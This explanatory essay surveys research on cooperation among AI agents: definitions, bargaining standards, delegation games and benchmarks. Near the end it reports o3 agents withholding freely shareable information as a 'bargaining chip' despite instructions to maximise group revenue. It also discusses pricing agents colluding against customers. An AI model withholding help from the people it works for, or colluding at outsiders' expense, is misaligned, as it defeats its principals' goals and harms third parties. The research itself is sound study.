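In *public goods* experiments, cooperating means contributing to a shared pot. *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation* (2025) reports a typical experiment from Namibia. Each of four players put between 0 and 10 coins into the pot, and the experimenter doubled the total and divided it equally among them. Players got back only half of each coin they gave, so a player who cared only about money would give nothing, but the group earned the most if everyone gave all 10 coins.

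How much someone contributes in a public-goods game does not show why they contributed. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (2022) attributes most of the apparent altruism to self-interested people who were still learning the game. Some people played with computers, which cannot benefit from generosity, and most of these players were confused about the payoffs. Contributions also fell most when players could see what they were earning.

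A rival study, *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, made players pass a quiz first and reported that at most 4 per cent misunderstood. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that in one of that study's two experiments, 74 per cent of players passed the quiz and then got another question about the game wrong. Kumar and colleagues scored language models by how few tokens they took from a pool, and those models may also have misunderstood their game.

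Economists also speak of cooperation in *repeated games*, where players keep to a deal because breaking it would leave them worse off later. A price cartel is the classic example. Suppose two firms each spend £4 to deliver a parcel, and customers send 100 parcels a day at a price of £8, always with the cheapest courier. If both firms charge £8, each makes a profit of £200 a day. A firm that charges £7.99 makes almost £400 for one day, but its rival then drops its price to £4 for good and neither makes any further profit. Let *δ* be the value today of a pound earned tomorrow. Keeping the price at £8 is worth £200/(1 − *δ*), which is at least £400 if *δ* is at least one half. With *n* firms the condition becomes *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, or 0.9 for ten firms, so large cartels are harder to sustain.

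A self-enforcing agreement can be unfair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory*, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose that Birch always cooperates and Ash defects on two days out of five. Ash then averages 2.4 and Birch 1.2. If the game never ends and the players care about their long-run average, this can be an equilibrium, because Birch would get only 1 if the agreement collapsed. The same is true of any other feasible averages that give each player at least 1, a result known as the *folk theorem*. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) surveyed the experiments and found that people cooperated more when cooperation could be an equilibrium.

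The black hamlet is a reef fish that produces both eggs and sperm. Mating partners take turns laying a few eggs for the other to fertilise. A fish that fertilised one batch and swam away would lose the chance to fertilise the next. Economists would call this exchange self-enforcing cooperation, and the biologists West and colleagues would call it mutual benefit.

### Teams, welfare and benchmarks

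Multi-agent learning often uses "cooperative" for tasks in which every agent receives the same reward. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define cooperative social intelligence this way. The word then describes the set-up, as it does in cooperative game theory, so a task still counts as cooperative if two vans fail at it by both picking the left door and blocking each other.

Dafoe and colleagues mean something broader: agents finding ways to improve their joint welfare, even when their interests partly conflict. They wanted the term to be precise enough to stay distinct from "aligned" or "beneficial" AI, and they argue that the problem is fairly well defined for any given situation and set of agents. But a lot depends on which agents are in the set. If it contains only Ash and Birch, their cartel raises joint welfare by £400 a day. If it also contains the customers, the cartel lowers joint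 welfare. The customers pay £400 more for the same 100 parcels, which cancels the firms' gain, and anyone who would have paid £5 to send another parcel no longer sends it. Dafoe and colleagues treat collusion as a possible downside of cooperative AI, which implies that colluding agents do cooperate.

In the glossary of their benchmark paper, *CooperBench*, Khatua and colleagues define *collaboration* as working together towards a shared goal. They define *cooperation* the same way, but add that an agent may also "altruistically" help another with something outside its own responsibilities. *Coordination* is the capability to act and communicate in accordance with others. West and colleagues would object to the word "altruistically", because the helper may lose nothing by helping.

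The score instead measures whether two agents' merged code passes the tests for both of the features they were asked to add, however they divide the work. In 77 per cent of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict. In the remaining tasks, two agents might pass even if they ignored each other.

### Four cases

These definitions come apart when applied to particular cases:

- **Cartel.** Ash's and Birch's pricing agents both charge £8, with no contract, and each would cut its price if the other did.
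- **Thermostat.** A thermostat keeps Ann's flat warm, and heat leaking through the wall lowers her neighbour's bill.
- **Helper.** Birch's agent spends ten minutes a day helping to unload Ash's van. This saves Ash twenty minutes, and Birch gets nothing back.
- **Orders.** A dispatcher orders two of Ash's agents to deliver half the parcels each, and both receive the same reward when all the parcels arrive.

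| Meaning of "cooperation" | What it needs | Cartel | Thermostat | Helper | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected because it benefits another | History | Depends on training | No | Depends on training | Depends on training |
| Working towards a shared goal (also the *CooperBench* glossary) | Intention | Yes, if both aim to keep prices up | No | Only if Ash's agent joins in | Yes |
| Cooperative game theory | Outside enforcement | No | No | No | No, since nobody agreed to anything |
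| Giving in public-goods experiments | Effect | Yes, among the firms | No, since it gives nothing up | Yes | No, since neither gives anything up |
| Keeping a deal in a repeated game | Enforcement by the players | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shared-reward teamwork | A common reward | No | No | No | Yes |
| Improving joint welfare | Effect, and perhaps intention | Yes for the firms, no if customers count | Only if intention is irrelevant | Yes, if minutes count equally | Yes |

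No case counts as cooperation under every definition. More definitions exclude the thermostat than any other case, but it would pass a test that, like *CooperBench*'s score, measures only results.

The four views rely on different rows of this table. Smith and colleagues look for joint gains, which are an effect. The argument that general intelligence brings cooperation mostly concerns enforcement, through programs that read each other's code or agents that merge. Supporters of training for dispositions care about cases like the helper, where nothing forces the agent to be kind. People who expect capable AIs to cooperate may therefore mean that AIs will make binding deals, while people who think developers must train AIs to cooperate want them to treat people well even when those people have nothing to bargain with. Both could be right.

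Agreeing on a definition of cooperation would not settle the question of how easily AIs will cooperate. Dai and Dafoe both have in mind agents that reach deals and keep them, but they still disagree on it.

### What can be checked in an AI system

Effects are the easiest to check. For bacteria that release a useful molecule, West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, recommend growing producers and non-producers separately and then together. If producing the molecule is cooperative, producers should grow better than non-producers when the strains are apart but worse when they are mixed, because non-producers can then use the molecule without spending resources to make it. Researchers could compare groups of helpful and unhelpful software agents in the same way.

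Removing enforcement can test whether cooperation depends on it. If the cartel's agents cut their prices when they learn that today is the last day, the threat of future losses was probably keeping them to the deal. If Birch's agent keeps unloading Ash's van when nobody could reward or punish it, something other than enforcement explains its help.

A behaviour's history should be easier to study in AI than in elephants, because developers can keep records of training. But outsiders often can't see those records, and a record of rewards does not show which effect of a behaviour earned them. Waibel and colleagues could find out by rerunning evolution 500 times with different relatedness, costs and benefits. Nobody could afford to retrain a large language model that often. A developer could instead fine-tune copies of one model on two versions of a task, one in which helping benefits the partner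 and one in which it doesn't. That would isolate the effect of the extra training, but not the effect of the human writing the model had already learned from.

Intention is the hardest to check. Researchers can adapt tests used on animals, such as whether an agent waits for a delayed partner or asks another agent to join in. Language models can also explain themselves, but contestants in the Concordia contest complained that their agents said one thing and did another. Looking inside the model might help, although West and colleagues warn against confusing how a behaviour works with why it evolved. People may punish cheats because it feels satisfying, but that doesn't explain why evolution made it satisfying. Similarly, researchers who found that a model tracks its partner's welfare when deciding whether to help would know more about how it decides, but not whether training had favoured helping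 because the partner benefited.

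## What counts as success

The effects of cooperation are fairly easy to check, but deciding whether they amount to success requires a standard, and reasonable standards can conflict. Suppose Ash and Birch want to share a depot and have three possible sites. If they can't agree on one, they carry on as before and neither gains anything. The highest figure in each of the last three columns is in bold.

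| Site | Ash's gain | Birch's gain | Sum | Product | Lower gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docks | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| Station | 7 | 3 | 10 | **21** | 3 |
| Hill | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no available change would be a joint gain. All three sites are Pareto efficient, because moving the depot from one to another always leaves one firm worse off. Failing to agree is the only inefficient outcome, since both firms prefer any site to none.

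Economists have several standards for choosing among efficient outcomes. The *utilitarian* standard is the highest sum, which here means the docks. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the deal with the highest product of the parties' gains over no deal. Here it is the station, because moving there from the docks cuts Ash's gain by 30 per cent but triples Birch's. The *egalitarian* or worst-off standard makes the lower of the two gains as high as possible, which means the hill.

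A division is *envy-free* if no party would rather have another's share. The table doesn't show whether the sites meet this standard, because it leaves out how much Birch would value Ash's part of the depot. An envy-free deal can still be wasteful. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a test in which two agents divide two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent values a unit of the first good at 2 points and a unit of the second at 1, and the other agent's values are reversed. If they split both goods equally, each gets 150 points. If each takes all of the good it prefers, each gets 200. Neither agent envies the other in either case.

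*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) found that when two language model agents negotiated over shared resources, both asked for the same amount in 12.5 per cent of rounds. Almost half of those rounds ended with a worse result than the agents could have reached. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split equally most often and GPT-5 Mini least often.

The least demanding standard is avoiding costly conflict. It rules out a breakdown in which both firms lose, but agreeing on any of the three sites would satisfy it.

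### Points have no common size

The gains in the table stand for preferences. If Ash thinks a guaranteed depot at the station is exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of one at the docks, then the station must be worth 70 per cent as much to Ash as the docks. The numbers 7 and 10 express this, but so do 0.7 and 1. Dividing all of Ash's gains by ten therefore changes nothing about what Ash wants or would accept, but it changes the table:

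| Site | Ash's gain | Birch's gain | Sum | Product | Lower gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | **1** |
| Station | 0.7 | 3 | 3.7 | **2.1** | 0.7 |
| Hill | 0.4 | 4 | **4.4** | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The hill now has the highest sum, and the docks are best for the worse-off firm. The station still has the highest product, because every product has shrunk by the same factor.

Anyone who uses the sum or the worst-off standard must therefore decide how to weigh Ash's points against Birch's. Economists call this an *interpersonal comparison of welfare*. It is easiest when both sides want only money, and harder when one wants quiet streets and the other wants fast deliveries. Smith and colleagues avoided this comparison by counting cooperators instead of adding up payoffs.

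Another way to avoid the problem is to rescale everyone's payoffs before adding them. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) sets each party's payoff at 0 for no deal and 1 for its best deal. The docks then score 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, the station 0.7 + 0.75 = 1.45, and the hill 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* uses the same scale, but the goal is to give both parties an equal fraction of their best deal. This also favours the station, where Ash gets 70 per cent of its best deal and Birch 75 per cent.

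Rescaling makes the result depend on deals that nobody chooses. Suppose a fourth site, by the airport, would give Ash 1 and Birch 8. Birch's best deal is now worth 8, so its gains from the other sites shrink when rescaled. The rescaled sum becomes highest at the docks, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to the hill. Adding the airport changes both results, even though neither standard selects it. The Nash product is still highest at the station.

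Peitler objects to how the product treats chance. If two people claim one indivisible item, the product is highest when an arbitrator tosses a coin for it. An arbitrator who maximizes the product must therefore strictly prefer the toss to both of its possible results, which contradicts the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Some philosophers and economists reply that giving both people a chance is fairer, and that fairness should take priority over the theory. Peitler answers that people may value a public toss because they like being treated equally, but that a secret toss would not have this benefit.

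The product also depends on what happens without a deal. Suppose Birch can credibly threaten to lower Ash's score by 10 points if the talks fail. Ash's gains over no deal rise to 20, 17 and 14, and the products become 20, 51 and 56. The hill, which Birch prefers, now has the highest product. This makes the product an awkward measure of cooperative skill, because a threat can change which site counts as best.

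Evidence about which deals people consider best counts against the plain sum, but it does not settle which standard to use. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked American adults to choose the best compromise among three health proposals that would affect three equal groups. In one scenario, one proposal would save the groups $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit, and another would save each group $51. The first has the higher sum, and the second has the higher product. When the two standards disagreed, 54 per cent of responses favoured the product and 17 per cent the sum, where random guessing would give each 33 per cent. When people had charts to help them compare the proposals, support for the product rose to between 67 and 76 per cent. People also preferred the product to the worst-off standard. However, *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026)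 cites an experiment in which people leaned towards the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

The choice of standard may not often matter. Moore and colleagues generated scenarios from a wide range of numbers, and the sum and the product disagreed in 17 per cent of them. In a large set of dilemmas about self-driving cars, the two disagreed in only 0.7 per cent of cases. Moore and colleagues call both figures rough because the rate of disagreement depends heavily on the numbers involved.

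### Two principled agents and no depot

When standards disagree, agents that follow them faithfully can do very badly. Suppose Ash's agent will accept only the site with the highest sum, and Birch's only the site that is best for the worse-off firm. Both standards are impartial, since swapping the firms' names would not change what they recommend. But one agent insists on the docks and the other on the hill, so the firms get no depot, which is the worst result by either standard. Either agent would have done well if paired with a copy of itself, since both would have accepted the same site.

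Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call this problem *normative disagreement* in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They trained agents separately, as two companies might, and then paired them in games. Some games, like the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, had one obvious way to cooperate. Others had several efficient outcomes that favoured different players. In the simplest of these, the players get 4 and 1 if both choose the first option, 2 and 2 if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently.

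Some of the agents used a version of tit-for-tat. They learned to play their part in the best outcome by a given standard, and punished partners that departed from it. The standard was either the sum of payoffs or that sum minus a penalty for inequality. Other agents learned with LOLA, a method that accounts for how the partner is learning and needs no explicit standard.

In games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. In the other games, pairs with the same standard did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs with different standards did much worse. LOLA agents from separate runs also failed to cooperate, because training had led them to different efficient outcomes. A developer can therefore give an agent a standard without meaning to.

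In one game that shows how much the pairing mattered, two players collect coins on a grid. They can take some coins only by stepping on them together, which benefits one player more than the other. Under the inequality-averse standard, the player who benefits less may sometimes take another kind of coin alone. A score of 0 means cooperation broke down, and 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two standards.

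| | Second player: sum | Second player: inequality-averse | Second player: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player: sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First player: inequality-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First player: accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Pairing players with different standards did severe harm in one arrangement (0.12) and almost none when the standards were swapped (0.92). In the harmful arrangement, the second player probably took coins when the first considered it cheating, and the first punished it. With the standards swapped, neither player would have claimed more than the other allowed. If this explanation is right, disagreement over standards does the most damage when each agent's standard favours its own side, and a firm may well choose such a standard for its agent.

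The agents that accepted either standard could tell disagreement from cheating. If the partner seemed to be following the other acceptable standard, they chose again at random between the two. They punished only partners that followed neither. This flexibility prevented most of the failures, but a stubborn partner can exploit it. If Ash's agent would accept the docks or the hill and Birch's insists on the hill, Ash always ends up with 4 instead of 10. Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off is fundamental, because an agent that accommodates more kinds of partner gives some of them a reason to be stubborn. Their agents also knew each other's payoffs and worked from a list of acceptable standards written by the researchers, advantages that real agents may lack.

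Those agents had no way to discuss their standards. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), pairs of language models with different ethical leanings debated for three rounds how to allocate hospital care. Neither agent's own allocation was ethically adequate, but their joint allocation could satisfy fairness criteria that neither would have met alone. Disagreement about standards can therefore improve the result, provided that the agents reach a joint decision.

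### Making a breakdown cheaper

Agents that can't agree on who should get the better deal may still be able to agree to make conflict less harmful. One way is a *safe Pareto improvement*, an agreement that leaves nobody worse off however the original dispute would have ended. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, the game in which two vans meet in an alley.

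Suppose a collision would cost each firm 9, and Birch can take a long detour as well as drive on or reverse. The detour leaves the street clear for Ash and is worth 8 to Ash and 0 to Birch. Birch would never take it unprompted, because it always gets more by reversing. But the detour produces a larger total than any other outcome, so Ash could pay Birch to take it.

Before the vans move, each agent writes "drive on" or "reverse" on a slip of paper. Both have already bound themselves to a result for every pair of slips:

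| Ash's slip | Birch's slip | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | Drive on | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Drive on | Reverse | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Reverse | Drive on | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Reverse | Reverse | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the first row, for example, a weighted coin flip determines whether the vans really collide or both reverse. In the second, Birch takes the detour and Ash pays it 3. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the agents have the same reasons to write "drive on" as they would have had to actually drive on. Whatever they would have done in the alley, neither is worse off and at least one is better off. They don't have to agree on who ought to reverse, or even on what would have happened.

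The method requires binding commitments and, in this version, payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games to test how often it would work. In 7.5 per cent of them, the players could agree on a single outcome at least as good for both as anything that might otherwise happen. Slips and payments raised this to 46 per cent, but in most of the additional games only one player could gain.

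In about 8 per cent of all the games, both players could gain but preferred different improvements. A player got on average only 9 per cent of the most it could have gained when the other player's preferred improvement was adopted. The agents then have to bargain over which improvement to adopt, but if they break off talks, they only return to the original game.

### Scoring welfare and gullibility together

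A single welfare score also may not show how easily others could take advantage of an agent. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure both welfare and this vulnerability. It adapts Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate and fight over territory. The standard game has one winner and a fixed total to share, so every outcome is Pareto efficient and has the same sum, and neither criterion can distinguish good play from bad.

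In the new version, each player scores points every winter equal to its supply centres minus its armies and fleets. The game ends after a set number of years, and each player tries to score as many points as it can. Everyone can score well by disarming, but a disarmed country is easy to invade.

The welfare score multiplies the seven players' average yearly points and takes the seventh root. If one player gets nothing, the score is zero however well the others do. The second score, *exploitability*, is how much more a player could get by exploiting the others than by playing as they do. To estimate it, Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that began by playing like GPT-4. Once the others had largely disarmed, or after three years, it switched to playing like a program trained to conquer territory in the standard game. It disarmed again near the end to collect its points.

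Groups of GPT-4 copies achieved the highest welfare of the models tested. Claude 2.0 also did better than players that moved at random, but many of the other models did not. However, even a single exploiter could profit at the expense of the models that had cooperated, which disarmed beside openly aggressive neighbours and kept attributing peaceful motives to them.

These results describe models from 2023, and each condition had only five games. The two scores also leave open how much exploitability should count against high welfare. In the welfare games, all seven players were copies of one model. Copies are likely to share a standard of fairness, so a high score does not show that the model could reach a deal with a partner whose standard differs.

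### A standard for skill

A measure of skill should not penalise agents for conflicts of interest that they cannot remove. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes the highest welfare available from the *ideal* welfare, which would result if everyone could have their favourite outcome at once. For the depot, the best available average is 5.5, at the docks. The ideal average is 7, with 10 for Ash and 4 for Birch, but no site offers that, so even perfect negotiators could not reach it.

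Pareto efficiency is the least disputed standard. It needs no comparison between Ash's points and Birch's, and missing a deal that both agents would have preferred is hard to defend. But it doesn't determine how they should divide the gains. A deal worth 6 to Ash and 2 to Birch would be inefficient, because the station gives each of them one point more. The docks are efficient, but Birch would prefer the inefficient deal. An agent that accepts any efficient deal, however little its principal gets, would also score perfectly on a test of efficiency alone.

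Stastny and colleagues suggest considering only deals that are best by at least one impartial standard. If the only efficient deals pay (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second has a lower sum, product and minimum, so insisting on it looks unreasonable. But this filter also depends on units. If the first party's payoffs are divided by 100, the second deal has the higher sum. The filter is reliable only when the parties' payoffs share a common scale or when it excludes standards that need one.

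Avoiding damaging conflict is a narrower aim, and agents can agree on it even if they disagree about fairness. It may be the most useful standard when a failure to cooperate would mean a war and not just the lack of a depot. But it is too weak as a general definition of cooperative skill, because two agents that never fight and never trade would meet it.

An agent's skill is probably best measured by how often it reaches efficient deals with varied partners, including those with different ideas of fairness. Its principal's share and its exploitability would need separate scores, because agents can bargain differently and still produce similar total gains. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that, in the same trading game, people made concessions out of fairness, language models accepted most offers, and agents based on statistical decision theory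 bargained hard and often refused.

### People outside the deal

All these standards also depend on whose payoffs they include, as the verdict on the parcel cartel did. Suppose a depot at the docks would send vans past houses at night, lowering the residents' payoff by 6 points on the same scale as the firms' gains, while the other sites would disturb nobody. If the residents count, the total at the docks falls from 11 to 5, and the station has the highest total. The docks would also no longer be a joint gain over having no depot, because the residents would be worse off.

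Counting everyone makes the Pareto standard very strict. A rival courier that loses customers to the more efficient firms would also be worse off, so almost no business deal would be a joint gain. The sum allows small losses to outsiders in return for larger gains, but somebody must decide how to weigh one group's losses against another's gains. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that this decision could provoke conflict, unless a few people are allowed to make it for everyone. It adds that failing to agree is most dangerous when AI systems impose substantial harm on others; otherwise, the parties only miss out on the gains from cooperation.

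Mukobi and colleagues say that collusive agreements at other players' expense are "not globally cooperative", although their scores do not distinguish collusion from other cooperation. Hammond and colleagues count collusion as a type of failure, along with miscoordination and conflict. But firms that fix prices use much the same skills as firms that share a depot, so a payoff score can distinguish the two only if it includes the customers' payoffs.

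## Whether skill can be separated from willingness and from alignment

Payoffs also don't show why agents did badly. If Ash's and Birch's agents fail to share a depot, the cause may be a lack of skill, a lack of willingness or poor alignment with their firms. Some researchers have tried to separate these causes with mathematics, and others with experiments on language models.

### Two sets of payoffs

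Sourbut and colleagues study *delegation games*, in which each principal leaves every decision to one agent. The agents' choices produce one set of payoffs for the agents (the *agents' game*) and another for the principals (the *principals' game*). An agent's payoffs represent what it pursues, which may not be what its principal wants.

In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between the Autobahn (A) and a beachfront road (B). A car gets a payoff of 6 for taking A and 2 for taking B. Congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take A, and by 2 if both take B.

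| Routes | Payoffs of the first and second car | Payoffs of their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Both take A | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| First takes A, second takes B | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| First takes B, second takes A | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Both take B | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the Autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and average 3. They would average 4 if they split up, but this is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the car that moved to the beachfront would drop from 3 to 2. Tossing a coin for the Autobahn would benefit both cars, since each could then expect 4. But the loser of the toss would get 2 on the beachfront and could get 3 by taking the Autobahn anyway, so the cars need some way to commit to the result.

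Unlike the cars, the passengers agree on the best outcome, in which the first car takes B and the second takes A, the Autobahn. The first car takes the Autobahn only because it does not share its passenger's taste for scenery. If it shared that taste, it would leave the Autobahn to the second car without any deal, and the passengers would average 5. A coin toss between the misaligned cars would raise the passengers' average only from 2.5 to 4.

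### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues measure alignment and capability separately, for single agents and for groups. All four measures run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Formula | For the two cars |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | 1 − half the distance between the agent's rescaled payoffs and its principal's | 1/3 and 5/6 |
| Individual capability | (payoff − worst available) ÷ (best available − worst available), given what the others do | Depends on how they drive |
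| Collective alignment | 1 − the average distance between each agent's rescaled payoffs and the group's | 1/3 |
| Collective capability | (welfare the agents reliably reach − welfare at the worst equilibrium) ÷ (highest possible welfare − welfare at the worst equilibrium) | Depends on how they drive |

Rescaling removes differences in units. For the cars, it means subtracting the midpoint of a player's payoffs and dividing by the largest number left. In the order of the first table, the first car's payoffs become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and its passenger's become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap between them is 4/3, in the outcome the passenger likes best. Half of that is 2/3, which gives an individual alignment of 1/3. The theorems also allow for several other ways of measuring distance.

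Individual capability is how well an agent responds to what the others do. If the other car is on A, a car can get 3 by taking A or 2 otherwise, so one that takes A nine times out of ten averages 2.9 and scores 0.9. Collective capability is how far the agents get beyond what selfish play would give them. Two perfectly rational cars that could reliably average 3.5 would score 0.5, because 3.5 is halfway between 3 and 4. For agents that respond imperfectly, the starting point is lower.

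The measures had to meet five conditions. Any combination of scores must be possible. Perfect alignment must mean identical preferences, and zero individual alignment must mean opposite ones. Maximally capable agents must achieve the highest welfare available to them, and the highest available to their principals if they are also aligned. If all the players want the same thing, they must all be able to get their favourite outcome at the same time. Changing the units must not change the scores as long as the relevant preferences stay the same.

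The condition that any combination be possible is the most relevant to whether skill and alignment are separate. Sourbut and colleagues prove that it holds. The proof is easy because their measure of alignment depends on the payoffs and their measure of capability depends on how the agents play, so one can change the payoffs without changing how the agents play. This shows that the concepts are distinct, but not that a developer could train an agent to be more skilful without also changing what it pursues.

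### Faithful, rational and badly off

Better alignment would have been enough in the example with the cars, but it would not help in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where faithful, rational agents both defect. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be almost total. Suppose two agents get 0.99 each if both cooperate and 0.01 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other agent gets 0. Their principals then get 0.01 each instead of 0.99. With other numbers, the loss can be arbitrarily close to the whole range of possible payoffs.

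Agents can also fail to cooperate when they want nearly the same thing. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two people each claim compensation of between £2 and £100. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but if the claims differ, the person who claimed less gets £2 more and the other gets £2 less. Their payoffs never differ by more than £4, so their interests are almost identical. But if both claim £100, either can get £101 by claiming £99 instead. The other then does better to claim £98, and so on until both claim £2, which is the only equilibrium.

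Even agents with perfect scores for capability and individual alignment may not give their principals the highest total payoff. If Birch's agent in the depot example counts each of Birch's points as ten, it still has exactly Birch's preferences, so it is perfectly aligned. But the highest sum of the agents' payoffs moves from the docks to the hill, so agents that maximise that sum will choose the hill. The result is Pareto efficient for the firms, but it favours Birch.

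The main theorem puts these problems together. Let the principals' shortfall be the highest average payoff they could have had minus the one they get. Then:

shortfall ≤ M + r × [(*w*₀ − *w*ε) + (1 − CC) × (*w*\* − *w*₀)] + R

M grows with the misalignment between agents and principals and is zero if every agent is perfectly aligned. Inside the square brackets, *w*\* is the highest average the agents could reach, *w*₀ is their average at the worst equilibrium, and *w*ε is the worst average they could settle at given their actual individual capabilities. CC is their collective capability, and r converts the agents' units into the principals'. R accounts for the kind of unequal weighting that sent the firms to the hill. The shortfall is zero if alignment, individual capability, collective capability and weighting are all perfect.

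A separate theorem about collective alignment limits how far the best available welfare can fall below the ideal, which no amount of skill can reach.

To illustrate the theorems, Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes, fixed three measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth. The principals' average payoff rose with each measure. The researchers judged alignment more important than capability in this example, because coordination is easy in such small games. Payoffs still depended on each measure in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, although the theorems' guarantees became looser. The researchers chose a level of capability and picked outcomes consistent with it, rather than having agents find a deal, so the results provide little evidence about whether skill and alignment can be separated in real systems.

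### Where willingness fits in

None of the four measures is a measure of willingness. Suppose one pair of cars cannot arrange a coin toss, and another pair can but is not inclined to. Both pairs end up on the Autobahn, and both score 0 for collective capability, because the score depends only on the welfare they reach. Sourbut and colleagues designed the score this way to cover commitments, norms, communication and any other means of cooperating. As a result, their measures do not separate skill from cooperative disposition, though they do separate it from alignment.

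One could treat unwillingness to cooperate as a preference and classify it as a matter of alignment. This works for spite, since an agent that likes others to lose has interests opposed to theirs. It works less well for an agent that would gain from a deal and knows how to make one, but has learned to turn down every offer.

Skill and willingness may be impossible to separate completely when it comes to commitment. Other cars will agree to a coin toss with a car known to honour the result, giving it an expected payoff of 4, but they will refuse if it is known to break such deals, leaving it with 3. A disposition to keep promises therefore lets an agent make credible ones, if others can detect that disposition. Dafoe's distinction between skill and disposition is clearer when something outside the agent enforces the deal. For example, a fine for taking the Autobahn out of turn would let both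 cars commit, whatever their dispositions.

### An experiment in which helping is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut tried to separate skill from willingness in language models by removing every reason not to help. Ten copies of one model play the staff of a firm. The firm's records consist of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent starts with a few pieces and always has two tasks, each of which requires four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what.

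The game lasts 20 rounds. In each round, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and hand in finished tasks any number of times. An agent earns $10,000 for each task it hands in. Sending a piece neither costs nor earns money, and the sender keeps its copy. Every agent is instructed to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue. A simple program that requests everything it needs, sends whatever others request and hands in tasks at once completes 204 tasks on average, which serves as the ceiling.

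An agent might fall short of the ceiling because it doesn't answer colleagues or because it doesn't ask for the right pieces. To separate these causes, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one condition, software requested every missing piece for the agents, so they only had to reply and submit their tasks. A skilled but unwilling agent should do badly here. In the other condition, software truthfully answered every request. Unwillingness to answer could not lower scores in this condition, so a low score would point to incompetence at asking or submitting.

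| Model | Tasks completed, normal game (% of ceiling) | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 could clearly ask for information and submit tasks, but groups of o3 agents did very badly when they relied on one another's replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash was good at replying but bad at asking. A single score would have put the two models fairly close together, at 17 and 30 per cent, although they failed for different reasons.

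The researchers then tried three fixes. Spelling out the best policy (request what you need, send what others request, submit at once) raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 63. Paying the sender $1,000 for each piece raised it to 100, about half the ceiling. GPT-5-mini gained more from the instructions (99 per cent) than from the payment (75 per cent). Hiding the other agents' earnings, public notices and the agent's own earlier notes more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's small output but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's by 15 per cent.

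### Unwilling or mistaken?

Yadav and colleagues conclude that models such as o3 deliberately withheld information. They required every agent to write "private thoughts" before acting, then searched 8,807 of these notes for words such as "withhold" and "leverage". Such language appeared in 39 per cent of o3's notes and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One of o3's notes described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". o3 was also able to send information, since it answered 60 per cent of requests truthfully in the normal game.

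But another of o3's notes suggests a misunderstanding. It planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although it would have kept its copy anyway. The prompt printed in the paper instructs agents to "transfer" information without stating that the sender keeps a copy. An agent that expected to lose a piece might hold on to it for its own task while sincerely trying to raise the group's revenue. It could have discovered its mistake by sending one piece and checking its own list, but only if it had thought to do so.

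The $1,000 payment does not show whether o3 was unwilling to share or misunderstood what sharing involved, because it would persuade an unwilling agent and also compensate one that wrongly believed it was giving something up. A more direct test would be to add a sentence to the prompt explaining that senders keep their copies. If o3 then shared freely, its earlier failure to share came from a misunderstanding.

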